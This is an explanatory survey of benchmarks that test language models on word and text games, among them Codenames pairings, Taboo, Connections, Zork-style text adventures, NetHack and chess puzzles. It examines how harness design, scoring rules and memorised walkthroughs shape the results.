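*Improving Cooperation in Language Games* treats a Codenames program as having an internal model of its partner, which must be accurate for the program to play well. In a matched pair, the partner is a copy of the program, so the model is perfectly accurate. The clue-giver only has to use its own word associations, and it would do exactly the same with any other partner.

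### What happened when the partners changed

Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval tested matched and mixed pairs of both word-vector programs and language models in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (posted December 2024; published in *IEEE Transactions on Games*, 2025). They began with 15 language models and dropped six that could not keep to the rules or the required format. Under the official rules, an invalid clue ends the turn and gives the other team a free word, but here the harness asked for another clue, up to ten times. It rejected any clue that contained a word on the board, including harmless ones such as "education", which contains *cat*.

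In the main experiment, one team played without an opponent and tried to find its nine words in as few turns as possible. Each pair played 100 boards. Lower scores were better, and a pair that hit the assassin scored 25. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 (an open model from Meta) played in every combination. OpenAI's reasoning models and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek each played only with a copy of itself, because of cost or usage limits. The table shows some of the pairs. "Combined" is a program that joins the Word2Vec and GloVe vectors end to end.

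| Clue-giver | Guesser | Mean score | Games lost | Mean turns when not lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | GloVe | 5.24 | 0% | 5.24 |
| GloVe | Combined | 5.42 | 0% | 5.42 |
| Word2Vec | Word2Vec | 6.81 | 0% | 6.81 |
| GloVe | Word2Vec | 12.21 | 24% | 8.17 |
| Word2Vec | GloVe | 12.35 | 22% | 8.78 |
| o1-preview | o1-preview | 8.41 | 13% | 5.93 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | 9.81 | 10% | 8.12 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | 10.18 | 8% | 8.89 |
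| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.01 | 22% | 7.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 12.34 | 30% | 6.91 |

When paired with copies of themselves, all three word-vector programs beat every language model. They picked no wrong words in 300 games, as the argument about distances predicts. GloVe paired with Word2Vec did more than twice as badly as GloVe paired with GloVe, and lost nearly a quarter of its games. Such programs had already shown this weakness in a 2019 competition, where they were perfect with their own copies but worse with others.

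Changing partners had little effect on the language models' results. The four that played in every combination averaged 10.5 in matched pairs and 10.9 in mixed ones, and their best result came from a mixed pair, with GPT-4o giving clues to Gemini. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to a wider range of teammates than the older programs do.

The advantage is real but smaller than it sounds. The four combinations of Word2Vec with a different program averaged 11.6 turns, 0.7 worse than the mixed pairs of language models. Claude giving clues to GPT-4o did as badly as the worst word-vector pair. Changing partners hurt the language models little, mainly because they had done only slightly better with copies of themselves.

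The pairs of GloVe and Combined also suggest a mundane explanation for the steadiness. They scored 5.42 and 5.86 together, depending on which gave the clues, because half of Combined's numbers are GloVe's. Sharing numbers didn't guarantee such a result, since Combined did much worse when it gave clues to Word2Vec, with which it also shares numbers. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they too may share most of their associations, and pairing them may then add little variety. A harder test would pair a language model with a word-vector program, but Stephenson and colleagues kept the two groups apart because the older programs produced errors when a clue was outside their vocabulary. They suggest that later work could avoid this problem by having a word-vector program give the clues and a language model guess.

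### How much a loss should cost

The mean scores combine speed and safety. If a pair loses a share *L* of its games and takes *t* turns on average in the others, then

mean = (1 − *L*) × *t* + *L* × 25.

For Llama this gives 0.92 × 8.89 + 0.08 × 25 = 10.18, and for Claude 0.78 × 7.06 + 0.22 × 25 = 11.01. Llama comes out ahead although it needed almost two more turns whenever it avoided the assassin. The figure of 25 comes from the earlier competition and has no basis in the rules of the board game. With a cost of *c* instead, the two models tie when

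0.92 × 8.89 + 0.08*c* = 0.78 × 7.06 + 0.22*c*,

which gives *c* ≈ 19. If a loss costs less than that, Claude is the better player. Chance could also have decided the order, because the gap of 0.83 turns is slightly smaller than its standard error, about 0.9 if the games are independent.

The two models did play differently, with Llama's clues referring to 1.3 words on average and Claude's to 2.0. Across all the pairs of language models, those whose clues referred to more words tended to lose a larger share of their games (rank correlation 0.82). Only o1-preview was both bold and fairly safe, giving clues for nearly two words and losing 13% of games.

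Stephenson and colleagues also had matched pairs play the full game, in which two teams race to finish first. Claude beat Llama in 117 of 200 games. They call Claude the best model in this version, but it was best only in games where it played red and went first. Across both colours, excluding games between copies of the same model, GPT-4o won 56.5% and Claude 54.7%. A ranking of these models on the single-team game therefore reflects how well each model's risk-taking suited the scoring more than how well it understood words.

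### Harder words and a faster opponent

Hakimov and colleagues kept the partner the same and varied the board and the opponent. Each of 14 models played with a copy of itself against a programmed opponent that never made a mistake and uncovered a fixed number of its own words per turn, normally one. The experiment had 13 conditions with ten boards each. A single formatting error ended the game, so this harness was much stricter than the one Stephenson and colleagues used.

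The study reports every condition for seven of the stronger models. The averages below are across those seven and count only games without formatting errors.

| What varied | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| Related words | All on one side: 100%. Spread over the board: 16% |
| Assassins | None: 66%. Five: 20% |
| Opponent's words per turn | None: 73%. One: 37%. Two: 3% |
| Kind of word | Concrete: 60%. Abstract: 32% |
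| Meanings per word | One: 56%. Several: 34% |
| Frequency in English | Rare: 50%. Common: 34% |

With ten boards per condition, the result for any one model is very uncertain. GPT-4o did slightly better with abstract words than with concrete ones, but that may be chance. Averages across models are steadier, and most match what one would expect of people, except on word frequency. Hakimov and colleagues expected common words to be easier, as they would be for human players, but the models won more often with rare ones. Perhaps common words have so many associations that a clue for one tends to fit others by accident, though nobody has tested this.

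An opponent that uncovers two of its eight words per turn finishes in four turns, so the models had to find nine words in about four turns to win. Only DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than two words per turn, and it was the only model to win any of these games. The other six models scored zero because they were too slow, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they understood the clues.

DeepSeek-R1's results also show how much a model's ranking depends on the set-up. It won 53.2% of the games it completed, more than any other model, but ranked below o3-mini because formatting errors, such as leaving out the label "CLUE:", ended 14.6% of its games. In the study by Stephenson and colleagues, formatting errors did not end the game, but there was no race and choosing the assassin carried a 25-turn penalty. DeepSeek-R1 paired with itself had the worst mean score of the nine matched pairs in that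 study.

Some failures occurred because the clue-giver misjudged what its partner could work out. On a board with five assassins, o3-mini gave the clue "black" for all nine of its words, including wind, glove and shakespeare, and its partner hit an assassin. On a board of abstract words, it gave "beyond" for afterworld, existentialism and imposition, but the guesser first chose extent and endlessness, which belonged to the opponent. The team lost that game after uncovering seven of its own nine words and four of the opponent's eight.

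Hakimov and colleagues see some pragmatic reasoning in the same game. When the clue "doubt" failed to lead the guesser to "existentialism", o3-mini tried "spirit", and that worked. This is weak evidence of thinking about a partner, because the harness lists the words still to be found on every turn, and a clue-giver with no memory of its partner's mistake would also have tried a new clue.

### Whether Codenames tests theory of mind

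A Codenames clue works only if the guesser connects it to the right words, so a good clue-giver has to predict how the guesser will interpret it. Stephenson and colleagues add that strong human players adjust to their teammates, for instance by giving a clue about medieval history to someone who knows the subject, or an easier clue to a beginner.

A clue-giver can predict a partner without thinking about the partner, by consulting its own associations with the clue and assuming that everyone shares them. For a matched pair the assumption is correct, and GloVe, which nobody would credit with a theory of mind, plays better than any of the language models. Success in a matched pair is therefore not evidence of theory of mind unless something else about the play supports it. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) compares Codenames with the simplest coordination game in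 economics, in which two players choose separately and do well if their choices fit together. It proposes using Codenames to measure how compatible two language models are. Compatibility is a property of a pair, so a player can be highly compatible with one partner and incompatible with another.

One of the best clues in the study by Stephenson and colleagues was "Hogwarts, 3", which o1-preview gave for school, spell and lion. Hogwarts is the school in the Harry Potter books, and o1-preview's partner found all three words. None of the word-vector programs had "Hogwarts" in its vocabulary. Most people would get the clue, but it would be useless with a partner who had never heard of Harry Potter. Because o1-preview was playing with itself, the game doesn't show whether it would have chosen a different clue for such a partner.

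The mistakes are more informative. GPT-4o gave "picnic, 2" when its team's remaining words were plate, trunk and beach. The guesser chose plate and then jam, which was a wrong word but fits "picnic" much better than trunk does. Llama gave "spark, 2" when bolt was the assassin. In both cases the clue-giver had a list of the words to avoid but failed to account for how its partner would connect one of them to the clue.

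Guessers made a similar error with the numbers. After the clue "wizard, 1", an OpenAI reasoning model correctly chose staff, then also guessed hood, which belonged to the other team. Hood does go with wizard, but by giving the number 1 its partner had indicated that only one word was intended. People normally use the extra guess to pick up a word they missed on an earlier turn. The best language model in the study was among the worst at using what its partner had told it. o1-preview went beyond the number in 14.2% of its turns and o1-mini in 16.0%, whereas GPT-4o never did so when paired with a copy of itself.

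Better evidence would come from a partner with different associations and enough turns for the agent to learn them. *Adapting to Teammates* takes this approach with an agent that changes the language model behind its clues to suit its current teammate. Language models could easily be tested the same way: a model would play a series of games with one partner, and researchers would check whether its clues improved more for that partner than for others. Prompting alone has not produced such gains. In 2024, Sidji and Stephenson tried several prompting methods on GPT-4, including one that made it write out its reasoning. The methods made its clues bolder or more cautious but did not significantly improve its results.

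Another approach is to ask the model directly what another player will think. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a board game in which each team has four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. One player gives hints for a sequence of these numbers, and an opposing interceptor, who does not know the keywords, tries to guess the sequence. In one example, the model had given the hints "slope", "wedding" and "fabric" for 1-4-3 and then had to predict the interceptor's guess. It noted that the interceptor did not know the keywords, but then considered whether the interceptor would connect "slope" with the keyword "hill", which the interceptor could not have known. One answer does not establish a general failing, but the question tests the model's ability to reason about another player's knowledge more directly than a win rate in Codenames does.

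### Playing with people

People are the partners that matter most in practice, and they differ from language models more than language models differ from one another. People had a good deal of trouble playing with word-vector programs. Stephenson and colleagues mention the clue "Perry" for "Mexico" and "berry", which an identical program can follow but hardly anyone else can. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which human players preferred an agent built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to the other agents of the time.

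The most relevant recent experiment used pictures instead of a board of words. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), one partner described abstract figures made of geometric shapes and the other had to identify them. Partners who do this repeatedly can develop a convention, such as both calling one figure "the skater". The researchers compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and pairs of one person and GPT-5. They did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, and they made people paired with GPT-5 wait for a random time so that matching would look the same. The analysis included 109 of the 168 people recruited.

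Human pairs and GPT-5 pairs formed conventions, but mixed pairs did not. GPT-5 received nearly the same instructions as the human players, so different rules are unlikely to be the reason. It ran at low reasoning effort, and a later model or more time to think might do better. Even so, an experimenter who had tested GPT-5 only with itself would have concluded that it adapts to its partner, and would have been wrong about human partners, the case most users care about.

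### Codenames in 2026

The largest recent set of Codenames games comes from a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses the results. Teams submitted 944 agents for four games, including four-player Codenames. In the final stage, 339 of the 879 Codenames games (38.6%) ended because a clue-giver broke the rules with a clue that gave away a word on the board, down from 85.4% in the opening stage.

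These errors make the ranking hard to interpret. An agent can do well by giving dull but legal clues while others disqualify themselves, and the organisers say that the Codenames results mix strategy with rule-following. The second chances in the study by Stephenson and colleagues may have hidden many such errors. How often the errors occur also depends partly on the harness. One of the successful teams had its model write code that compared possible clues with the assassin and the opponent's words, which left the model with less to check itself.

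In a ranking over Codenames and two other games, a Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters finished ahead of agents that used GPT-5 with prompts alone. Its developers trained it on the games with reinforcement learning and recorded the type of each rule violation so that the model could learn from it. The ranking does not show how much of the model's improvement came from following the rules and how much from better strategy, or how well the model would do on Codenames alone.

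Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained small models on a simplified Codenames without neutral words or an assassin. Their method is interesting here because it avoids matched pairs. When the model in training gave a clue, a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the guessing. If *T* is the set of the team's words, *N* the set of other words and *G* the set of guesses, the reward was

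|*T* ∩ *G*| / |*T*| − |*N* ∩ *G*| / |*N*| − (share of guesses that are not on the board).

If the board has four words of each kind and the guesser finds three right ones and one wrong one, the reward is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. Because the reward depends on another model's guesses, a private code that only the clue-giver could read would earn nothing. The clue-giver might still learn habits that suit Gemini specifically, so a fair test would change the guesser again after training. Deshpande and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the training helped with other tasks. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved on eight of ten creativity tests, but only modestly.

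The models that Stephenson and colleagues compared are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison between matched and mixed pairs remains more useful, because its main lesson is about how to design the test. A stronger model playing with its own copy would raise the same question.

### Taboo, Wavelength and Connections

Hakimov and colleagues ran their games in clembench, a collection of conversational games that has kept a public ranking of language models since 2023. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works using Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using it or certain related words. A program called the game master passes messages between two copies of a model, each of which receives the rules only for its own role. In one game, the game master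 told the first copy of Llama 3.1 to describe "ugly" without using "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". The copy answered with "something that is not pleasing to the eye". The game master checked this clue and passed it to the second copy, which guessed "eyesore", and then asked the first copy for another clue.

Clembench usually tests a model paired with itself, which limits what the results show. Human players scored 80.5 out of 100 on Taboo and 72 on the word-guessing game Wordle, and averaged 86.9 over four games. The best model in the ranking at the time, o3-mini, averaged 82.2 on the same four.

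The overall clembench score also includes the ability to follow the format. Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, gives the formula as

score = (average share of games completed without a violation) × (average quality of those games).

In a competition in 2026, the small model Qwen3.5-2B completed 27.2% of its games with an average quality of 39.2 out of 100, for a score of 10.7. After Li trained it on games of this kind, it completed 78.6% with an average quality of 49.5 and scored 38.9. Most of the improvement came from finishing more games, and only a little from playing them better. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 60.3 without special training. The score alone is not a reliable measure of conversational skill, because it combines completion rate with quality. Li found that the small model's remaining mistakes in Wordle were often very simple, such as repeating a guess the game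 had just rejected.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) used a game based on Wavelength, which resembles Codenames but has a scale instead of a board. The clue-giver sees a target between 0 and 100 on a spectrum, such as cold to hot, and gives a phrase meant to lead the guessers to that point. "A warm bath" might suggest 70 to one player and 55 to another, so players have to judge how others use the scale. GPT-5-mini won 66% of its games, GPT-5 57%, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 31%. Each model appears to have played 35 games, seven against each of five others, so GPT-5-mini's lead over the larger GPT-5 is three wins and may well be luck.

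Connections, a daily puzzle from the *New York Times*, uses word associations but has no partner. The player sorts 16 words into four groups of four, and many words seem to fit more than one group. Stony Brook University's *New York Times Connections Game Defeats the Best AI Models* (2024) reports that in late 2024 the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved 18% of more than 400 puzzles. On a separate public benchmark, o1 had reached 90.7 by February 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' description of *nyt-connections*, so the benchmark's maker added decoy words to each puzzle. In June 2026 The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 92.7% in one of the Connections rankings. These sources score the game differently, so the later results can't be compared exactly with the 18%, but models clearly became much better at finding hidden links between words. That removes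 one possible cause of bad clues in Codenames, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell which of those links its partner will see.

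## Text adventures and dungeon games: benchmarks played in words

Most of the world in a text adventure is hidden at the start, whereas a Codenames player can see the whole board from the first turn. The player has to explore by typing commands, remember what they find, and use it much later. The descriptions and commands are in ordinary language, so a model can't fail by misreading a picture or reacting too slowly. The difficulty is keeping track of a long series of events and working out what to do next.

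### How a text adventure works

Text adventures, or interactive fiction, were most commercially successful in the 1980s, when the American company Infocom sold Zork and many similar games. The program describes a place, the player types a short command such as "open mailbox", and the program describes the result. The screen shows no map or list of commands, so the player has to find out which commands work and where each exit leads. *Low Impact Fruit* explains that the goal of Zork is to find treasures in a dungeon and put them in a case, with points for both. Players can't carry everything at once, so they have to leave things behind and remember where they are.

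In the following invented game, the player is exploring an old water mill.

| Turn | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | open cupboard | The kitchen cupboard contains rubber boots and a jar of grease. |
| 13 | take boots | Taken. |
| 14 | go north | You are in the yard. Paths lead north and east. |
| 15–86 | (exploring elsewhere) | |
| 87 | turn wheel | The sluice wheel has rusted solid. |

The player now needs the grease, but the latest description doesn't mention it. The model has to recall the jar from 75 turns earlier, work out that it took only the boots, and retrace the way back to the kitchen from its moves since. If it types "put grease on wheel" at once, the game will respond only that it has no grease. Mistakes can also take a long time to show. If the player had used up the grease as lamp fuel on turn 20, the wheel would be stuck permanently, and the game might not indicate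 that winning had become impossible.

### Generated games and games by human authors

Researchers mostly use two platforms for such tests. TextWorld, from 2018, generates its games from a grammar, a set of rules for combining rooms, objects and phrases. In its cooking games, the player has to find the ingredients for a recipe and prepare a meal. Jericho, from 2020, connects an agent to existing games that people wrote for human players.

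TextWorld is the better platform for controlled experiments. A researcher can add rooms or steps while keeping everything else the same, and a newly generated game has no walkthrough on the web. But all its kitchens work in much the same way, so a model that does well in them may still fail when a puzzle follows no familiar pattern. Jericho tests this, because the people who wrote its games tried to surprise players. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that these games range from an office worker's ordinary morning to a Lovecraftian horror story, and that some take 17 commands while others take more than 500. However, a researcher can't easily change one feature of a Jericho game, and the web contains solutions to many of them.

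The first tests of chat models on games like Zork date from 2023. Cui and colleagues recall that even the best models of the time had trouble with games meant for human players. Their benchmark, TALES, combines the two platforms with three other sets of artificial tasks, and its results now include models from 2026. The table shows the average share of available points earned by two of the models tested. o3 played each task five times and Claude Fable 5 once.

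| Source of tasks | Tasks | Commands in a walkthrough (average) | o3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld (cooking) | 10 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| TextWorldExpress (faster versions of TextWorld games) | 16 | 33 | 91.9% | 100% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 12 | 6 | 88.3% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld (elementary science) | 30 | 42 | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Jericho | 54 | 87 | 15.7% | 22.8% |

The best models now score close to the maximum on the artificial tasks, so these tasks no longer separate them. The low scores on Jericho partly reflect the limit of 100 commands per game. A player who typed in a published walkthrough would have 58.2% of the points by then. That is a fairer comparison than 100% for Fable 5's score of 22.8%, which is still far lower.

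The overall TALES score hides the contrast because it weights every task equally. A model that solved all the artificial tasks and earned nothing on Jericho would score 55.7%. Fable 5 has the highest overall score at 64.2%, and o3 has 58.7%.

Cui and colleagues gave the models only a short prompt, which told them to aim for the highest score and suggested typing "help" when stuck. They did not want to give away information that a player would normally have to discover. Such information can matter a lot, at least for a weak model. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the TextWorld games with their prompt and 39% with one that listed every command that would work at that moment.

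Even a minimal harness can disadvantage some models, though. Claude Opus 4.8 often failed to stop after its first command and wrote an imaginary continuation of the game, which it then treated as fact. This happened in 478 of the 1,100 responses the researchers audited, and in matched cases it reduced the average score from 38.9% to 5.3%. They therefore had the affected Claude models submit each command through a tool. Without that change, a formatting habit would have looked like a severe failure of reasoning.

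### Playing with the hint booklet

A model that gets stuck in Zork may not know how to solve a puzzle, or it may know what to do and fail to carry it out. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, tried to separate these two causes using Infocom's official hint booklets. They had models play 25 Infocom games for up to 500 commands each, once without the booklet and once with its full text in the prompt.

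Each booklet lists questions that a player might have and answers them with increasingly explicit hints rather than step-by-step solutions. For the control panel at the dam in Zork I, the hints reveal that the player can turn a bolt with a wrench but must activate the panel first. Another hint mentions the buttons in the Maintenance Room. The model still has to find the room and the wrench, press the right button and get back to the dam.

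Phan and colleagues measured progress as the share of essential puzzles and milestones that a model completed. They did not use the games' own points because these often reward exploration that isn't needed to finish the game.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
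| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |

Without hints, no model finished any of the games. The hints raised GPT-5's progress by 32 percentage points, so a large part of its difficulty was finding the solutions. This is also evidence that GPT-5 had not memorised the games, because the hints would have added little if it could have recalled and followed a walkthrough for each one.

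GPT-5 missed 30% of the milestones even with the hints. Running out of commands explains only a small part of this, since a limit of 800 commands raised its progress to just 74.7%. The rest must come mostly from misunderstanding the hints or failing to act on them. Hints can be cryptic, so the failures don't purely reflect poor execution, but they can't be explained by a lack of guidance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 made almost the same progress without the hint booklets, but Gemini got 23 points further than GPT-4.1 when both had them. Gemini was evidently much better at using information. Haiku gained almost nothing from the booklets, so supplying the missing knowledge was not enough to make it a competent player. Each model played each game only once per condition, although averaging over 25 games reduces the noise in these comparisons.

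The harness saved the game after every command and let the model return to any earlier point, which raised the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than ten percentage points. It also discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn and kept only a brief explanation. OpenAI found that a similar restriction greatly lowered its models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, so keeping the reasoning might have raised scores here too.

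### Lost positions, loops and forgotten goals

The failures that Phan and colleagues describe are often simple. In Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up. In Zork I, models gave the Studio as the place where they had dropped a matchbook, when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. The harness kept the complete record of commands and results in the prompt, so the correct information was available in both cases. That record could exceed 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), and as it grew, models became more likely to repeat old actions than to make new plans.

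Cui and colleagues looked for such errors automatically by comparing each command with the game's true state. In the mill example, using an oil can that had never appeared would count as a hallucination, and trying to use the grease while it was still in the kitchen would count as acting on something out of reach. A second detector flagged commands that a model kept repeating after the game had rejected them. The ten models with the best overall scores averaged 4.4 to 9.5 detectable errors per game, compared with a median of 32 across all 76 model configurations.

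Reasoning before each move helped with only some of these problems. On Jericho, five strong model configurations with reasoning averaged 16.2% of the points, while five without it averaged 10.0%. The reasoning models were still making progress in the last 25 commands in 33.6% of playthroughs, compared with 19.5% for the others. But both groups fell into repeating cycles of actions in about half their games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Zork I without reasoning, reached 40 points by step 71 and spent its last 30 or so commands revisiting old rooms and retrying things that hadn't worked.

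Such wandering is hard to score because it looks much like exploration, and Cui and colleagues did not try to detect it automatically. The blog Entropic Thoughts reports the same tendency in tests on less famous games from an interactive fiction competition. Most models got stuck on some insignificant detail and made no further progress unless the prompt repeatedly included questions about their goals and the unsolved puzzles. A harness with such questions therefore takes over part of the task of remembering what the game is about.

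### Models that know the walkthrough

For the newest models in their study, Cui and colleagues raised the limit on Jericho to 500 commands and set reasoning effort to the maximum. Each model played all 54 games five times.

| Player | After 100 commands | After 500 commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |
| Published walkthrough | 58.2% | 95.8% |

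These are large improvements on anything from 2025, but memory partly explains them. On the first turn of Zork I, a summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Earlier models also knew parts of the walkthroughs, but they would start on a remembered sequence, then die or meet something unexpected and end up going in circles. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Astra does better mainly because it can recover from such setbacks and follow the sequence to the end.

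If they are right, a high score on Jericho now shows that a model can carry out a long plan and repair it when something goes wrong, which the models in *TextQuests* often failed to do even with the hints in the prompt. The score is much weaker evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles. A model that remembers the solution already has more help than a hint booklet would give it, so testing it without hints no longer shows what it can work out for itself.

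Repeating the hint experiment with current models would only partly show whether they already know the solutions. If the booklets still helped a lot, the model could not have known all the solutions. If they made no difference, the model might have remembered the solutions or worked them out, and the result wouldn't show which.

Models can still improve on Jericho. In 29 of the 54 games, GPT-6 Astra failed to reach the maximum score in any of its five attempts, although in 21 of those 29 a walkthrough would have reached it within 500 commands. The published *TextQuests* scores only cover models up to 2025. Current models would probably do much better, given how far GPT-6 Astra gets on Jericho, which, like *TextQuests*, includes Zork. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study called EvoTest also uses Jericho games, evaluating agents by how much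 they improve over repeated attempts.

Cui and colleagues recommend writing new games so that models can't rely on remembered walkthroughs. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, the blogger derekjames describes tests with a home-made adventure of ten rooms. The harness stored a map and an inventory, and made the model state hypotheses about the game, predict what its actions would reveal and revise its hypotheses afterwards. In June 2026, recent models all failed despite this help.

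Later that summer, Claude Opus 5 solved the game. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes one of its puzzles, a rotating room whose openings have to line up with gaps in the surrounding rooms. The passage from the foyer is open only when the rotating room's south opening meets the foyer's north gap. Earlier models often understood where the two rooms were but concluded that both openings had to face north. Claude solved the puzzle after gathering the necessary information. The author had written the game from scratch, so the solution can't have come from a walkthrough. This shows that recall isn't the only way current models solve text adventures, although one small game can't show how often a model would succeed without it.

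### BALROG and NetHack

NetHack also avoids the problem of memorised solutions, because it builds a new dungeon for each playthrough. It is the hardest of the six games in BALROG, a benchmark from November 2024. The others are BabyAI, where the player follows simple instructions such as fetching a key; Crafter, which resembles Minecraft; the puzzle game Baba Is AI; TextWorld; and MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from parts of NetHack.

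Epoch AI's *BALROG* explains that the model receives instructions, a list of valid actions and a description of what it can observe at each step. In BabyAI, the description might be "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward". Each game's score is an average over several playthroughs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board* reports that GPT-4o did best in the first results, with 32% overall, 78% in BabyAI and 33% in Crafter.

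BALROG can also show the model a picture of the game. In the first tests, several models did worse with the picture. The text already gave the key's position in steps, so the picture added little and may mainly have given the models something else to misinterpret. The result suggests that those models were bad at using images to make decisions, but it doesn't measure how well they could plan from text.

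NetHack presents the long-memory problem of text adventures in a harsher form. The player descends through more than 50 levels, fighting monsters and managing food and equipment. A single game can take tens of thousands of actions, and death ends it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is difficult to tell which of many past actions led to success or failure, and that people can take years to master the game without guides. The map is also hard to represent in text. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes how the usual software turns the game into sentences plus a map made of keyboard characters.

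A language model has probably read guides to NetHack, and Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRO-LONG* that an agent is likely to know the game's conventions. It may know which monsters are dangerous, but it has no list of moves to follow and must apply general advice to a dungeon that nobody has described. In this respect, NetHack is more like the hint condition of *TextQuests* than a game with a memorised walkthrough.

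NetHack's built-in points are a poor measure of progress. According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, a winner may have anywhere from a few hundred thousand points to several million. BALROG instead takes the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level the agent reached, and uses records of human games to find how often people who got that far went on to win. The starting position counts as 0% and victory as 100%.

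A score of 20% therefore means that roughly one in five people with a similar record eventually won. It doesn't mean that the agent completed a fifth of the game or would win one game in five. An agent can earn credit for depth by hurrying down the stairs with a character too weak to survive there, whereas most people who get that deep have prepared for it.

By this measure, the best playthrough released on the BALROG leaderboard scores 20.6%. It was the best of five attempts by GPT-6 Astra, whose typical result was presumably lower. BALROG's standard agent has no tools and sees only the last 16 observations, a severe restriction in a game this long. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 a coding tool and a complete log of its play, which it could search by writing programs. Its best first game scored 25.7%, above the best public result for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

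The agent also kept the log over five games in a row. GPT-5.6's best game in each series of five then averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same coding agent without the log. Its highest score was 40.8%, and it won none of these games. The log clearly helped, but the agent may have learned its way around one particular dungeon as well as how to play better, because all five games in a series used the same random seed, the number from which the program generates a dungeon.

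## Games with new or disguised rules

A model that has memorized a walkthrough of Zork can score well without solving the puzzles. To test whether it can solve them, researchers have to make memorization useless. They can set up new positions in a familiar game, hide familiar rules behind new names, write new games, or make the player discover the rules by playing. Choosing an obscure game, such as the card game Earthborne Rangers, may also help, but outsiders can't check how much the training data contains about it. None of these methods removes everything a model has already learned, but a fair test doesn't have to, since people also bring a lifetime of experience to a new game.

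### New positions in chess

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions that a program generated for the test. The program plays the first six moves on each side at random, then has the chess engine Stockfish finish the game at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches the finished game for positions with a single best move that the player missed. The program discards a position if the best move captures an undefended piece or uses a piece to capture a more valuable one. About one game in five produces a usable puzzle.

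Because the opening is random, the game departs from sequences that appear in thousands of recorded games. The model receives the position as a line of text and can use up to a million tokens to think. It answers with two squares, as in "b1c3", and the answer counts as correct only if it matches the engine's choice.

When Epoch AI launched the test in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players each tried a random sample of 20.

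| Player's rating | Correct | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% | 6.8 |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 |

Twenty puzzles are too few to rank these players. The one rated 2035 solved five more than the one rated 2265, and a score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The players also happened to get harder puzzles than average, since models score 5.4 percentage points lower on them than on the full set. The comparison suggests only that the models of December 2025 were no better than the weakest of these five players.

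In October 2026 an outside audit found that several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens before submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. Epoch AI changed the harness to prompt the model for an immediate answer when its tokens run out, and reran the available models. The new scores were broadly similar to the old ones.

Remembered moves don't help a model in a new chess position, but its general knowledge of chess still does. The pieces move as usual, and forks and pins work as they do in textbooks. A model that has learned such patterns from books deserves credit for applying them, though the result shows little about how it would handle a game with different pieces. Luo and colleagues make the same point about video games with generated levels, where success on unseen levels doesn't establish that an agent can play another game. Epoch AI makes only modest claims for its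 puzzles, which it considers a cheap test of spatial reasoning and planning.

### Formal rules and changed names

General Game Playing competitions describe their games in a formal notation called the Game Description Language. The following invented game is about as small as one can be:

```
(role walker)
(init (at hall))
(init (lamp lit))
(door hall cellar)
(<= (legal walker (go ?y)) (true (at ?x)) (door ?x ?y))
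(<= (next (at ?y)) (does walker (go ?y)))
```

The first four lines are facts. There is one player, the walker, who starts in the hall with a lit lamp, and a door leads from the hall to the cellar. In the last two lines, `<=` means "if", and `?x` and `?y` can each stand for anything, as long as each stands for the same thing throughout a rule. The fifth line allows the walker to go to a place if a door leads there from where the walker is, and the sixth puts the walker in that place on the next turn.

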